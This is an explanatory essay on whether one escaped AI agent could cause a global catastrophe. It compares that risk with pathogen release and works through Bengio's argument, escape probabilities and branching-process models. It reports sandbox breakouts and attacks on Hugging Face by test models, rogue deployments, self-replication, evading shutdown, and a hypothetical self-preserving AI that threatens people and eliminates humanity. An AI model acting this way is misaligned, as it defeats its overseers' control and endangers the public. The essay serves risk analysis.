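# Could a single escaped AI agent cause a global catastrophe? The argument, the evidence and the comparison with pathogen release

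## What counts as an escaped AI, a pathogen release and a global catastrophe

Some AI researchers argue that a single capable AI agent, running outside anyone's control and able to copy itself, could cause a global catastrophe, much as one released pathogen could start a pandemic. The argument uses terms from computer security and AI safety, such as "weights", "sandbox" and "rogue deployment", and from epidemiology and biosafety, such as "release", "introduction" and "reproduction number". Several of these terms have a looser meaning in the news than in technical writing. "Escape" is probably the most confusing, because headlines in 2026 used it for events that fell well short of a model leaving its developer's computers.

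### What an agent is and what keeps it running

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. On its own, the model only turns text or images into text. A fairly simple program makes it an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This loop can continue for minutes or days.

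The model consists of its weights, a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Each run of the loop is an instance. Instances of one model have the same weights, but each has its own task, tools and record of what it has done. A company may run many thousands of instances at once, and they share no memory unless something connects them.

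To keep running, an agent needs a machine with enough memory and fast enough processors for its model. The machine must stay on, and someone must either pay for it or fail to notice that the agent is using it. Getting such a machine is a serious obstacle for the most capable models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that if one of these models went rogue, it would have to copy its weights out or recreate them, and might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than a small model does.

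Most people who use a leading model never have a copy of its weights. Their computers send requests to a data centre, where the developer or a cloud company runs the model, keeps logs, sends bills and can cut off service. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public traces, describes an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own hardware, with no billing relationship and no third party able to see what it is doing.

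So an agent is located both where its model runs and where its commands take effect. Much of the confusion about escape comes from treating these as the same.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

A rogue agent acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, whatever the cause. Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four things such an agent might do: break in, break out, escape fully, or infiltrate an organisation as an insider. He says the first two have happened and the last two are hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

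Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system. Sourbut compares it with the viruses, worms and phishing that already cost the world trillions of dollars a year, which he calls largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching the holes. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Breaking out means reaching systems beyond the sandbox while the developer can still shut the agent down. The two can happen together, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI models under test left their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

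Neither act by itself moves the model's weights. The agent's commands reach new systems, but a developer who notices can still stop the process. In a full escape, the model runs on computers that its developer doesn't control and can't switch off.

In insider infiltration, an agent working inside an organisation takes the access that people gave it for its job and uses it against them. No barrier has to fail first. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains why this worries security specialists. AI agents working inside a company would need the broad access that a human insider has, but a human insider has few accomplices, whereas the agents could outnumber the people watching them. Outside attackers are also numerous, but they start with no access.

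Not everyone uses "rogue" so broadly. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the OpenAI models had merely cheated: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In his usage, an agent goes rogue only when it drops its assigned task to pursue a purpose of its own. The broad definition is practical because investigators can apply it without first settling what went on inside the model. But it covers both a badly executed task and a hostile plan, which may call for quite different remedies.

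### Rogue deployments

Sourbut's types describe acts, some of which lead to a rogue deployment. That concept comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which defines it as a deployment from which the developer's safety measures are absent. In an external rogue deployment, the weights leave the data centre and the model runs on hardware the developer does not control. In an internal one, the model runs unmonitored on the developer's own machines.

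A full escape therefore creates an external rogue deployment, as does a thief who steals the weights. Employees can create an internal one by running a model against the rules. Redwood Research suspects that internal deployments are harder to prevent than external ones, because weights are big files and a company can limit how much data leaves the building. But an internal deployment is easier to end once found, because the company knows where its data centre is and can shut it all down if necessary.

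The concept of a rogue deployment is useful because starting one may take an AI very few actions, and nobody monitors the AI afterwards. Causing a catastrophe while monitored should take a great many actions, unless the AI is wildly more capable than people, and monitoring could catch each one. Redwood Research therefore separates the loss of oversight from the harm that follows. It uses "catastrophe" only for the harm, so an AI that has only escaped the data centre has not yet caused one.

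The evaluation group METR uses a narrower definition. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission", which would exclude the thief's case because the thief knows what is running. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust, though METR expected that to change substantially within months. This judgement concerns what could have happened, so it is compatible with Sourbut's "hypothetical". It also rests partly on information that the companies chose to share, and any of them could have withdrawn silently partway through.

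Policy documents tend to use a broader phrase, "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". That includes cases where no agent escapes but people gradually hand over decisions and never get them back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2025 scheme that grades cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A deviation is low on both, a bounded loss of control is severe but easy to interrupt, and a strict loss of control is high on both. The scheme has no name for cases that are persistent but mild. An escaped agent that survived for years on rented servers and hurt hardly anyone would be one, which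 is why survival and harm need separate evidence.

### One of what?

"A single AI" can mean one running instance, one instance and its copies, one model with many instances, or one recipe that anyone can follow. People tend to mix up these meanings in ordinary talk, so a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a company runs 5,000 instances of a model called Heron. One of them, while working on the company's own software, moves itself to a rented server that the company cannot switch off. At this point, one instance has escaped. An agent has self-replicated when it has set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and within a week this one has set up forty on other servers. The other 4,999 instances are still following instructions, but their weights are identical to those of the escaped instance, so whatever made it misbehave may make some of them misbehave on a similar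 task, even with no contact between them. Then someone who has studied the episode publishes instructions for making several open-weight models behave the same way, and other people begin to follow them.

The number of AIs that have gone wrong depends on what counts as an AI. It is one if we count only the instance that left, and 41 if we include its copies. If the fault lies in the weights, all 5,040 running instances are suspect. The recipe doesn't correspond to any number of instances. The remedies also differ. Switching off the first server ends the first instance but leaves the other 40 running. Withdrawing Heron stops the 4,999 instances that were behaving but does not affect the 41. Even if the company did both, the next person to follow the recipe would start again from scratch.

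Writers on the subject switch between these senses, and some acknowledge it. Redwood Research refers to a singular model "for convenience" while granting that there may be many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses the second sense in its term "rogue replication", which describes an agent or a small set of agents becoming a self-sustaining population that outlives its task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses the fourth sense in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he writes that once a recipe for a rogue AI is public, one or a few people intent on mass killing would be enough to build it.

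The comparison with a pathogen fits the second sense best. An escaped instance and its copies correspond to one infected person and everyone in the chain of infections that person starts. The third sense is closer to a strain stored in many laboratories' freezers, and the fourth is closer to a published method for making that strain.

### Pathogen releases

A pathogen is an organism or virus that causes disease. Laboratories keep dangerous pathogens behind containment, the physical, technical and organisational barriers that stop something dangerous from leaving the place where people study it. The term also covers the barriers around an AI model. A pathogen release is the entry of a pathogen into people, animals or the environment, either by accident, as when a worker is infected or an air filter fails, or because someone spreads it deliberately. Many epidemics involve neither kind of release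 and start when a virus that was never contained passes from wild or farmed animals to people.

The terms "natural" and "engineered" describe the pathogen, not how it was released. A natural pathogen evolved without human design, while an engineered one has genetic material that someone altered or built. Either kind can be released accidentally or deliberately. A laboratory can accidentally release a virus it collected from bats, and an attacker can deliberately spread a bacterium found in soil. A claim that an outbreak began in a laboratory therefore doesn't imply that anyone engineered the virus.

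The first of these distinctions applies fairly easily to AI. An agent may escape through its own actions or somebody's carelessness, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people may decide to release highly agentic systems. The second is harder to apply because people build every model. Perhaps the nearest counterpart is the difference between a model as its developer issued it and one that somebody has retrained to remove its safety training. Official classifications can obscure the parallel with pathogens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control as a malfunction and biological risks as malicious use, although either kind of harm can begin with an accident or with intent.

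Two terms from epidemiology describe what follows a release. An introduction is one entry of a self-copying thing into a place where it could spread. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases, or copies, that each one produces. If R is 2, one case leads on average to two, those two lead to four, and the tenth round adds about a thousand. If R is 0.5, the chain dies out after an average of two cases, including the first. Some pathogens hardly spread between people at all. The standard example is anthrax, which can kill people who breathe in the released spores but rarely passes from them to anyone else.

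### How bad is a global catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is harm on the scale of many millions of deaths, or the lasting breakdown of societies. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković write that ten million deaths, roughly one in 800 people alive today, would clearly qualify, while ten thousand clearly would not. By that standard COVID-19 was a global catastrophe, since the World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The definition includes lasting breakdown to cover events whose toll would be hard to count, such as the lasting collapse of power supplies, food distribution and government across many countries.

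Extinction is the extreme case, and an argument that ten million people could die, about one in 800, does not show that the other eight billion or more could die too. Writers on AI often use other thresholds. Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI refers to harm to "a large fraction of humans", which is much more than one in 800, and possibly danger to the whole species. Redwood Research's examples of catastrophe include an AI amassing power or building superintelligence, which need not kill anyone at the time. Two people who each put the chance of "AI catastrophe" at ten per cent may therefore have different outcomes in mind and disagree a great deal about the risk.

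### Where the worry came from

The oldest version of the concern was about a machine's intelligence rather than copies of it running on rented servers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the idea into a scenario in which one system, far ahead of everyone else, takes control of the future. Escaping confinement was an early and almost incidental step in that scenario.

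Warnings about the step itself grew more specific as language models improved. In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra predicted that models might go around "official channels" and exploit security vulnerabilities to get their rewards, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. In 2023, programs such as Auto-GPT turned language models into agents by running them in a loop. Bengio wrote that year that the models of the time had little or no agency, but that Auto-GPT showed how people could turn them into goal-driven systems. His formal argument still assumed an AI smarter than all humans. Later accounts of autonomous agents often drop that assumption. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, defines rogue replication in a way that requires only that an agent can copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown.

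## The argument that one escaped agent could be enough

Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is structured roughly like a proof, with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. In it, he wrote that one or a few people with a recipe would be enough. Most of the essay concerns whether anyone could build a dangerous AI, and surprisingly little covers how such an AI would get loose or what everyone else would be doing about it.

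### Bengio's argument

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as one that could do catastrophic harm, and an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, possibly as steps towards goals that people gave it, and acts on them. He then adopts two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could run on many computers, pool what all the copies learned, and draw far more power than a brain. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses about a million watts.

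He derives three claims from these hypotheses. If both hold, people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously, since they already train weaker systems to pursue goals (claim 1). Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere (claim 2). Bengio's example is an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus to cut the human population, because its instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. Because nobody has found a reliable way to make an AI's goals safe, somebody could build a potentially rogue superintelligence once researchers know how to build one (claim 3).

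Claim 2 is probably the least substantial, though it sounds the most alarming. Bengio calls it "basically a consequence" of his definitions. He counts a system as potentially rogue if it merely could do harm, and anything much smarter than people, with goals that leave room for harm, could do so. The essay's substance is in its hypotheses and its accounts of how somebody might come to build such a system.

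In the simplest scenario, someone releases a rogue AI deliberately. Bengio argues that the few people who would like to kill on an enormous scale lack the means. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, especially if the code and hardware were easy to get. By contrast, he says, nuclear weapons take huge capital and expertise, and a single bomb destroys only a city or a region. But this scenario depends on a single person rather than a single escaped agent. The AI doesn't have to escape, since its builder wants it loose, and the builder can start as many copies as the hardware allows.

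His other routes don't require anyone to intend harm. An AI with an ordinary goal may adopt dangerous subgoals, such as getting more computing power. It may learn to control its own reward signal and then do whatever keeps the reward coming. Researchers who want to build humanlike machines could give them a survival instinct. Competition between companies, and between armies, favours systems that act with less supervision.

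### How the argument changed under criticism

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from later in 2023, lowered the level of intelligence that the argument requires. He wrote that an AI that mastered language but not robotics could still do great harm by persuading or paying people to act for it, and that a virus, the least intelligent entity of all, could destroy humanity. The virus example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks catastrophe requires genius, but a virus is dangerous because it infects people and spreads, and an AI of modest intelligence wouldn't necessarily have those properties.

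Bengio listed several obstacles to simply unplugging the AI, which he credits to Oliver Sourbut. The AI might gain power too fast, or too quietly for anyone to notice. Software is easy to copy, and the AI might copy itself or release something else that replicates, such as a computer virus. People who had come to depend on the AI might resist turning it off. Bengio was also doubtful about air gaps, which isolate a computer from outside networks. Operators still have to talk to the system, and it may influence them. An air gap also doesn't help if someone steals the weights or a careless developer doesn't use one.

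Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, described what a superintelligent AI with a goal of self-preservation might do after escaping. It would copy itself to many places across the internet, so that people would find it hard to turn off. It would use persuasion, threats and cyberattacks to gain influence. It would try to eliminate people, perhaps with a new virus, only after something like robotic manufacturing had reduced its dependence on them. In this scenario, the AI would still need human labour for some time after its escape, possibly a long time, and defenders could act during that period if they noticed.

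*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) grants that people and AIs might reach a deal, as rival states do. But such deals hold only while neither side can be sure of winning, and a self-preserving AI would have reason to break one once it was sure of winning. The paper refers to "one or more rogue AIs", so its argument depends little on the number. It bases its practical conclusion on the precautionary principle. Because the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, developers should not experiment with such AIs until they have evaluated the risk.

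By the end of 2025, Bengio had separated two dangers that his first essay treated together. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. The person with a recipe seems to belong mainly to the first category, and the escaped agent to the third.

### Five premises

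Without the assumption of superintelligence, the general argument has five premises:

1. A capable agent with harmful aims arises.
2. At least one such agent gets out of its developer's control.
3. It survives and multiplies.
4. It can turn the resources it gathers into catastrophic harm.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

"Harmful aims" covers any goal whose pursuit would do the damage, including one that a person typed in.

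Bengio spends most of the 2023 essay defending the first premise. He has since cited evidence as well as theory. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The new evidence included early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (roughly, a model's ability to tell when people are testing it).

Bengio mostly leaves the second premise implicit. In the deliberate case the builder lets the AI out, and in the others the AI already seems to be acting freely when the story begins. The 2023 essay mentions the third premise only briefly, saying that an AI can replicate on computers "to which it has access" so that it can learn faster. The 2024 paper presents copying as a survival strategy but offers no evidence that any system could carry it out. Researchers have since tested self-replication. For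 the fourth premise Bengio gives examples, such as an engineered virus, hacking and mass manipulation, usually in a sentence or two each. The fifth is missing from the 2023 essay.

Not every route to catastrophe requires all five premises. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a single action can have lasting consequences even if the system that took it stops running, which would make the third premise unnecessary. They also note that an agent doesn't need to escape if its operators have already given it broad access. Doubts about the second or third premise therefore lower the risk only from the route that the five premises describe.

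### The chance that at least one gets out

The second premise has a simple piece of arithmetic behind it. Suppose a developer runs an agent n times, and each run has the same small chance p of ending in an escape, whatever happens in the others. The chance that no run escapes is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one escape is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and n is a million, this is about 63 per cent. With a hundred thousand runs it is about 10 per cent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured p for a full escape.

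Ordinary testing would give little warning of a failure this rare, because a thousand test runs would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of showing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may behave well in a small trial and still fail somewhere among billions of requests. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in an unwanted way, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis or taking a power-seeking action. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests they examined, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of requests tested.

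Their result supports the general idea that rare failures appear at scale. It also suggests that a single value of p is too simple, because the probability varies from request to request and the danger may come from a few unusual ones. They didn't study escapes, which would normally take many successful steps in a row.

The formula is also wrong when runs are not independent. Runs of the same model aren't independent, because they share weights and so may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw that makes one run in 10,000 escape, and that without the flaw no run ever escapes. The average rate is still one in a million, but the chance of any escape in a million runs is now about 1 per cent, because escapes happen only if the model has the flaw. If it does, about a hundred of the million runs escape.

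| A million runs, with an average escape rate of one in a million | Chance of at least one escape | Average number of escapes, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1% | 100 |
| All runs behave identically | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

So for a given average rate, correlation makes a first escape less likely and a mass escape more likely. The lower chance of a first escape is only partly reassuring, because developers keep releasing new models. If each new model independently has a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one of fifty models has it is about 40 per cent.

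### Multiplying the whole chain

An escape satisfies one of the five premises. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given all the steps before it. If all five probabilities are 50 per cent, the product is about 3 per cent. If they are all 90 per cent, it is 59 per cent, and if they are all 10 per cent, it is one in 100,000. These figures are also illustrations, and they show how much the answer depends on inputs that are mostly guesses.

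People often estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose a chain has five steps and there are two equally likely futures, one in which AI is very capable and hard to control and each step has a 90 per cent chance, and another in which each step has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who estimates each step separately will give it a 50 per cent chance and get about 3 per cent for the whole chain. The correct answer is about 30 per cent, the average of 59 per cent in the first future and almost zero in the second. The separate estimates are wrong because the steps share a cause, so when one happens the others become more likely.

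Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards may also fail together if they rely on the same model, data source or infrastructure, so the number of safeguards is a poor measure of protection. A visible escape that does minor damage might instead make later steps less likely, by frightening governments and companies into much better defences. If the first four steps each keep a probability of one half and that reaction cuts the last to 10 per cent, the probability of the whole chain falls to about 0.6 per cent.

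The best-known worked example is from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. He asked for the probability that they cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and assigned these values to six steps:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65 per cent.
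- There are strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over a trillion dollars of damage: 65 per cent.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

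The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He called the numbers "subjective, unstable".

A long chain of steps may also bias the estimate downwards. Few people like to assign a probability as high as 98 per cent to anything uncertain, so each extra step tends to lower the final estimate whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument in three steps, and then by reversing the steps to describe how the world avoids catastrophe. He got about 5 per cent each time, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in the original six steps.

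Bengio used a shorter chain in his FAQ, as a poll for readers. Statement A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone then deliberately gives one a catastrophic goal, and C is that someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk is then:

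P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

With every value at one half, this gives about 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for five steps at one half. The result is higher because Bengio's chain has fewer steps and its middle step requires only B or C. The calculation assumes that B and C are independent once A is true. If the conditions that produce reckless developers also produce malicious ones, so that B and C always occur together, the total drops to 12.5 per cent.

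B and C both use the phrase "someone on Earth", so each involves calculating the chance of at least one occurrence, across people instead of runs. This is why Bengio could add that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much. Suppose 100,000 groups had access and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something catastrophic with it. The chance that at least one did would be about 10 per cent. With 100 groups, it would be 0.01 per cent. Restricting access works much less well when there are so many groups that, without the restriction, at least one would almost certainly do something catastrophic.

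### Why "could" is weaker than "would"

Bengio claims only that someone could build a rogue AI, and he acknowledges that this doesn't mean anyone will. He still argues that prudence is better than taking the chance, because there are several ways it might happen. That is a reasonable case for caution, but it is compatible with almost any probability above zero of a rogue AI being built.

The argument also needs all five premises to hold at the same time for a single agent, or a single group of copies. The premises may each be possible without being possible together. A small open-weight model could spread across ordinary computers, and a much larger model could perhaps do catastrophic harm, but the small one may be too weak and the large one may need hardware that it can't easily find.

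In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio later replied to the objection that the worry is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction-level harm at 5 per cent, which isn't tiny. He granted that nobody has a quantitative model and that such polls can't settle policy on their own. The 5 per cent figure is a sufficient reply to the Pascal objection, at least for people who trust the respondents. However, the survey covers harm from AI by every route, so it gives no figure for a single escaped agent.

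The chance of at least one escape is the important number only if a single escape is irreversible. Nearly every technology will have one-in-a-million failures if it is used at a large enough scale. Banks process fraudulent payments every day, and people cope because somebody can reverse the payment or absorb the loss. If each escape did limited damage before somebody ended it, total damage would be the better measure, and one escape in a million runs might be tolerable.

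The formula changes if some escapes can be contained. Let q be the chance that nobody can contain an escape once it happens. The chance of at least one uncontainable escape is then 1 − (1 − pq)^n. With p at one in a million and a million independent runs, setting q at 1 per cent lowers the result from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. It takes a hundred million runs to bring it back to 63 per cent. Much of the disagreement about small failure rates is therefore about q.

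Some writers think q could be high. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI that can reliably replicate has passed a "point of no return", after which shutting down servers no longer works and people cannot restore oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that shutting down a released, self-sustaining and catastrophically dangerous model could be extraordinarily difficult. It cites a RAND report that examines measures as drastic as disabling the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. These measures would be so difficult that there is good reason to doubt anyone could remove every copy. But a copy that nobody can delete may still lack the means to hurt many people.

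"Irreversible" can also describe the harm or its aftermath. Deaths are permanent even if defenders later delete every copy of the agent, but a society may rebuild after losing many millions of people. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate the risk of a permanent aftermath separately. They multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that it leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's capacity for civilisation or control over its future. They then add the probability that such a loss happens without a catastrophe, for example through a gradual handover of decisions. To cause a global catastrophe, the agent only needs to stay out of defenders' reach until it has done the harm.

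### The missing step

An early critic of Bengio's 2023 essay objected that it leaves out the step in which defenders fail. The essay argues that people could build superhuman rogue AIs and that some people might, and it infers the danger from that. The critic argued that by the time anyone can build such an AI, many others will probably have AIs of similar strength, so the question is whether a rogue AI would be catastrophic for that better-equipped world rather than for the world of 2023. The essay goes from the first of the five premises to the conclusion and skips the fifth.

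This seems right as a criticism of the essay, and some published models of the risk have the same gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies sudden loss of control as a single-agent risk and illustrates it with three stages from an admittedly fictional scenario: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity goes extinct. None of the stages includes anyone trying to stop the AI. Carlsmith's chain does better, because his fifth step allows for the world to get "its act together" after serious damage.

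Bengio added the step to his poll as statement D, and he answers the objection in his FAQ. He agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help against a rogue one. He worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds an improvement that, when scaled up, produces an AI far ahead of all the others. The defenders would then have more AIs, but much weaker ones.

His stronger reply doesn't depend on a jump in ability. In 2024 Bengio argued that a majority of good AIs might lose to a few equally able rogue ones if attack is easier than defence. His main example was biological weapons. An attacker can prepare one in secret, while the defender can start looking for a cure only once people are falling ill. Human attackers hold back partly because the disease could infect them too, but an AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have that reason.

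This is probably the best answer available, but it works only if at least one kind of attack is so fast and so hard to defend against that even well-equipped defenders lose. The fifth premise then depends more on facts about biology, public health and computer security than on facts about AI, though it also depends on how much other AIs can help with defence. Bengio appears to regard the question as open. In comments to a US advisory committee, he called for classified research on countermeasures against rogue AIs, which would make little sense if he thought defence was hopeless.

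### One escape, or every copy at once

In the scenario so far, one agent escapes and the world's other AIs carry on as before. Alternatively, all copies of a model could fail together. If the fault is in the weights, one event could trigger it in every copy, much as a date bug affects every computer running the same software.

A lone escaped agent starts with almost no resources. It has to find hardware, stay hidden and grow, and the developer can use its other AIs to look for the agent. Copies that fail together don't need to escape or multiply, because they are already running on thousands of machines with whatever access people gave them. If Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, failed this way, all 5,000 instances would misbehave on the same afternoon, perhaps including the ones the company uses to monitor the others.

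All copies failing together would fit the lower rows of the table, where escapes are unlikely but come in large numbers. Carlsmith's argument allows for this, because he asks whether power-seeking by many systems adds up to a disaster and does not require one system to cause it alone.

A coordinated failure may be easier to stop, because most of the copies run where the developer can reach them. A company that noticed in time could stop nearly all of them by switching off its data centres, if it were willing to lose the services that run there. It could not stop a lone escaped agent this way, but that agent would have far fewer resources. Coordinated failures can also be easier to find in testing. A flaw that makes every copy misbehave in a common situation will show up in a handful of tests of that situation, whereas testers will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. The shared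 flaws that survive testing are therefore likely to be ones whose trigger the testers never thought to try.

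## How far an escaped agent resembles a pathogen

Writers who compare an escaped agent to a pathogen usually do so to argue that a single escape could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Epidemiologists can calculate how often a single introduction of a disease leads to a sustained outbreak. The probability depends on R, the average number of people each infected person infects, and on how much that number varies from person to person. For some dangerous diseases, the probability is lower than most people would expect.

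### When one introduction is enough

R is an average, and an average above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. The first infected person may recover, or simply stay at home, before infecting anyone. Epidemiologists therefore model the start of an outbreak as a branching process, a kind of family tree in which each case produces a random number of new cases. Let q be the chance that the whole tree eventually dies out. (In the earlier formula for escapes, q stood for nearly the opposite, the chance that nobody can contain one.)

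Suppose the first case infects n people. Each of them starts a separate tree, and the outbreak ends only if all n trees die out, which has probability q multiplied by itself n times. If cases vary little, so that only chance separates one from another, n follows a Poisson distribution with average R. Averaging over all the possible values of n gives:

q = e^(−R(1−q))

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every chain dies out. When R is above 1, the correct value is a second, smaller solution, which is about 0.20 when R is 2 and 0.06 when R is 3. A single release of a pathogen with an R of 3 would therefore start a growing outbreak about 94 per cent of the time.

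But for many diseases cases vary a great deal. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues showed how much this matters in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005). They described the unevenness with a number k, the dispersion parameter. A very large k takes us back to the Poisson case, while a k well below 1 means that a few people cause most of the infections. For SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, they estimated k at 0.16. The equation for q becomes:

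q = (1 + R(1−q)/k)^(−k)

When R is 3 and k is 0.16, about 62 per cent of cases infect nobody, compared with 5 per cent under a Poisson distribution with the same R. At that value of k, a single introduction dies out about 76 per cent of the time, even though the average case infects three people.

| R | One introduction dies out (cases vary little) | Ten all die out (cases vary little) | One introduction dies out (k = 0.16) | Ten all die out (k = 0.16) |
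|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% | 90% | 34% |
| 2 | 20% | under 0.001% | 84% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | under 0.001% | 76% | 6.6% |

With a disease like SARS, a single introduction usually dies out, but among ten independent introductions at least one almost always keeps spreading. Three are enough for a better than even chance of this. Ten people infected at the same time count as ten introductions, so an outbreak that has got past its first few cases rarely ends by chance, and someone has to bring R down to stop it.

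The value of k is less certain than these percentages suggest. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* estimates k with and without the people at the ends of recorded chains, who have no known onward infections. These people may have infected nobody, or investigators may have missed the people they infected. Leaving them out raises the estimates of k about tenfold and gives a median of 0.87 for SARS. With that value and R still at 3, a single introduction would die out about 36 per cent of the time. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* cites early modelling that put k for COVID-19 close to the value for SARS.

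### A reproduction number for software

For an agent, R would be the average number of working copies that each copy sets up before it stops running. R equals the rate at which a copy makes others multiplied by how long it lasts. The extreme case is Slammer, a computer worm that spread in January 2003. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that each infected computer at first infected about seven others a minute. If each had stayed online for an hour, with plenty of vulnerable computers still available, R would have been about 420. The usual estimate for measles, one of the most contagious human diseases, is 12 to 18. To keep Slammer's R below 1, defenders would have had to disconnect each infected computer within about nine seconds on average.

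Nobody has measured R for AI agents in the wild, because there are no known cases to count. Sourbut still classes full escape as hypothetical. O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware had been copying itself for decades but that he knew of no case in the wild with a local language model. Researchers have had models copy themselves between machines prepared for the purpose, but R depends on more than the success rate in such a test. It also depends on how often an agent would find a suitable machine outside the laboratory and how soon somebody would switch it off. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates both R and k for an infection passing between agents in a simulation, where the three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others.

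Harmful behaviour might also spread from one agent to another. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would continue harmful work that another agent seemed to have begun. On normal tasks, the four model set-ups took prohibited actions 0 to 5 per cent of the time. When an agent inherited a record of harmful work already under way, the figure was 40 to 95 per cent, higher than when the researchers asked it directly to do the harmful thing. An agent that almost never starts such work may therefore be quite likely to continue it. The researchers wrote the records with a modified model and inserted them by hand, so they did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. Such an outbreak would not need new copies of an agent, because the behaviour would spread among agents that people were already running.

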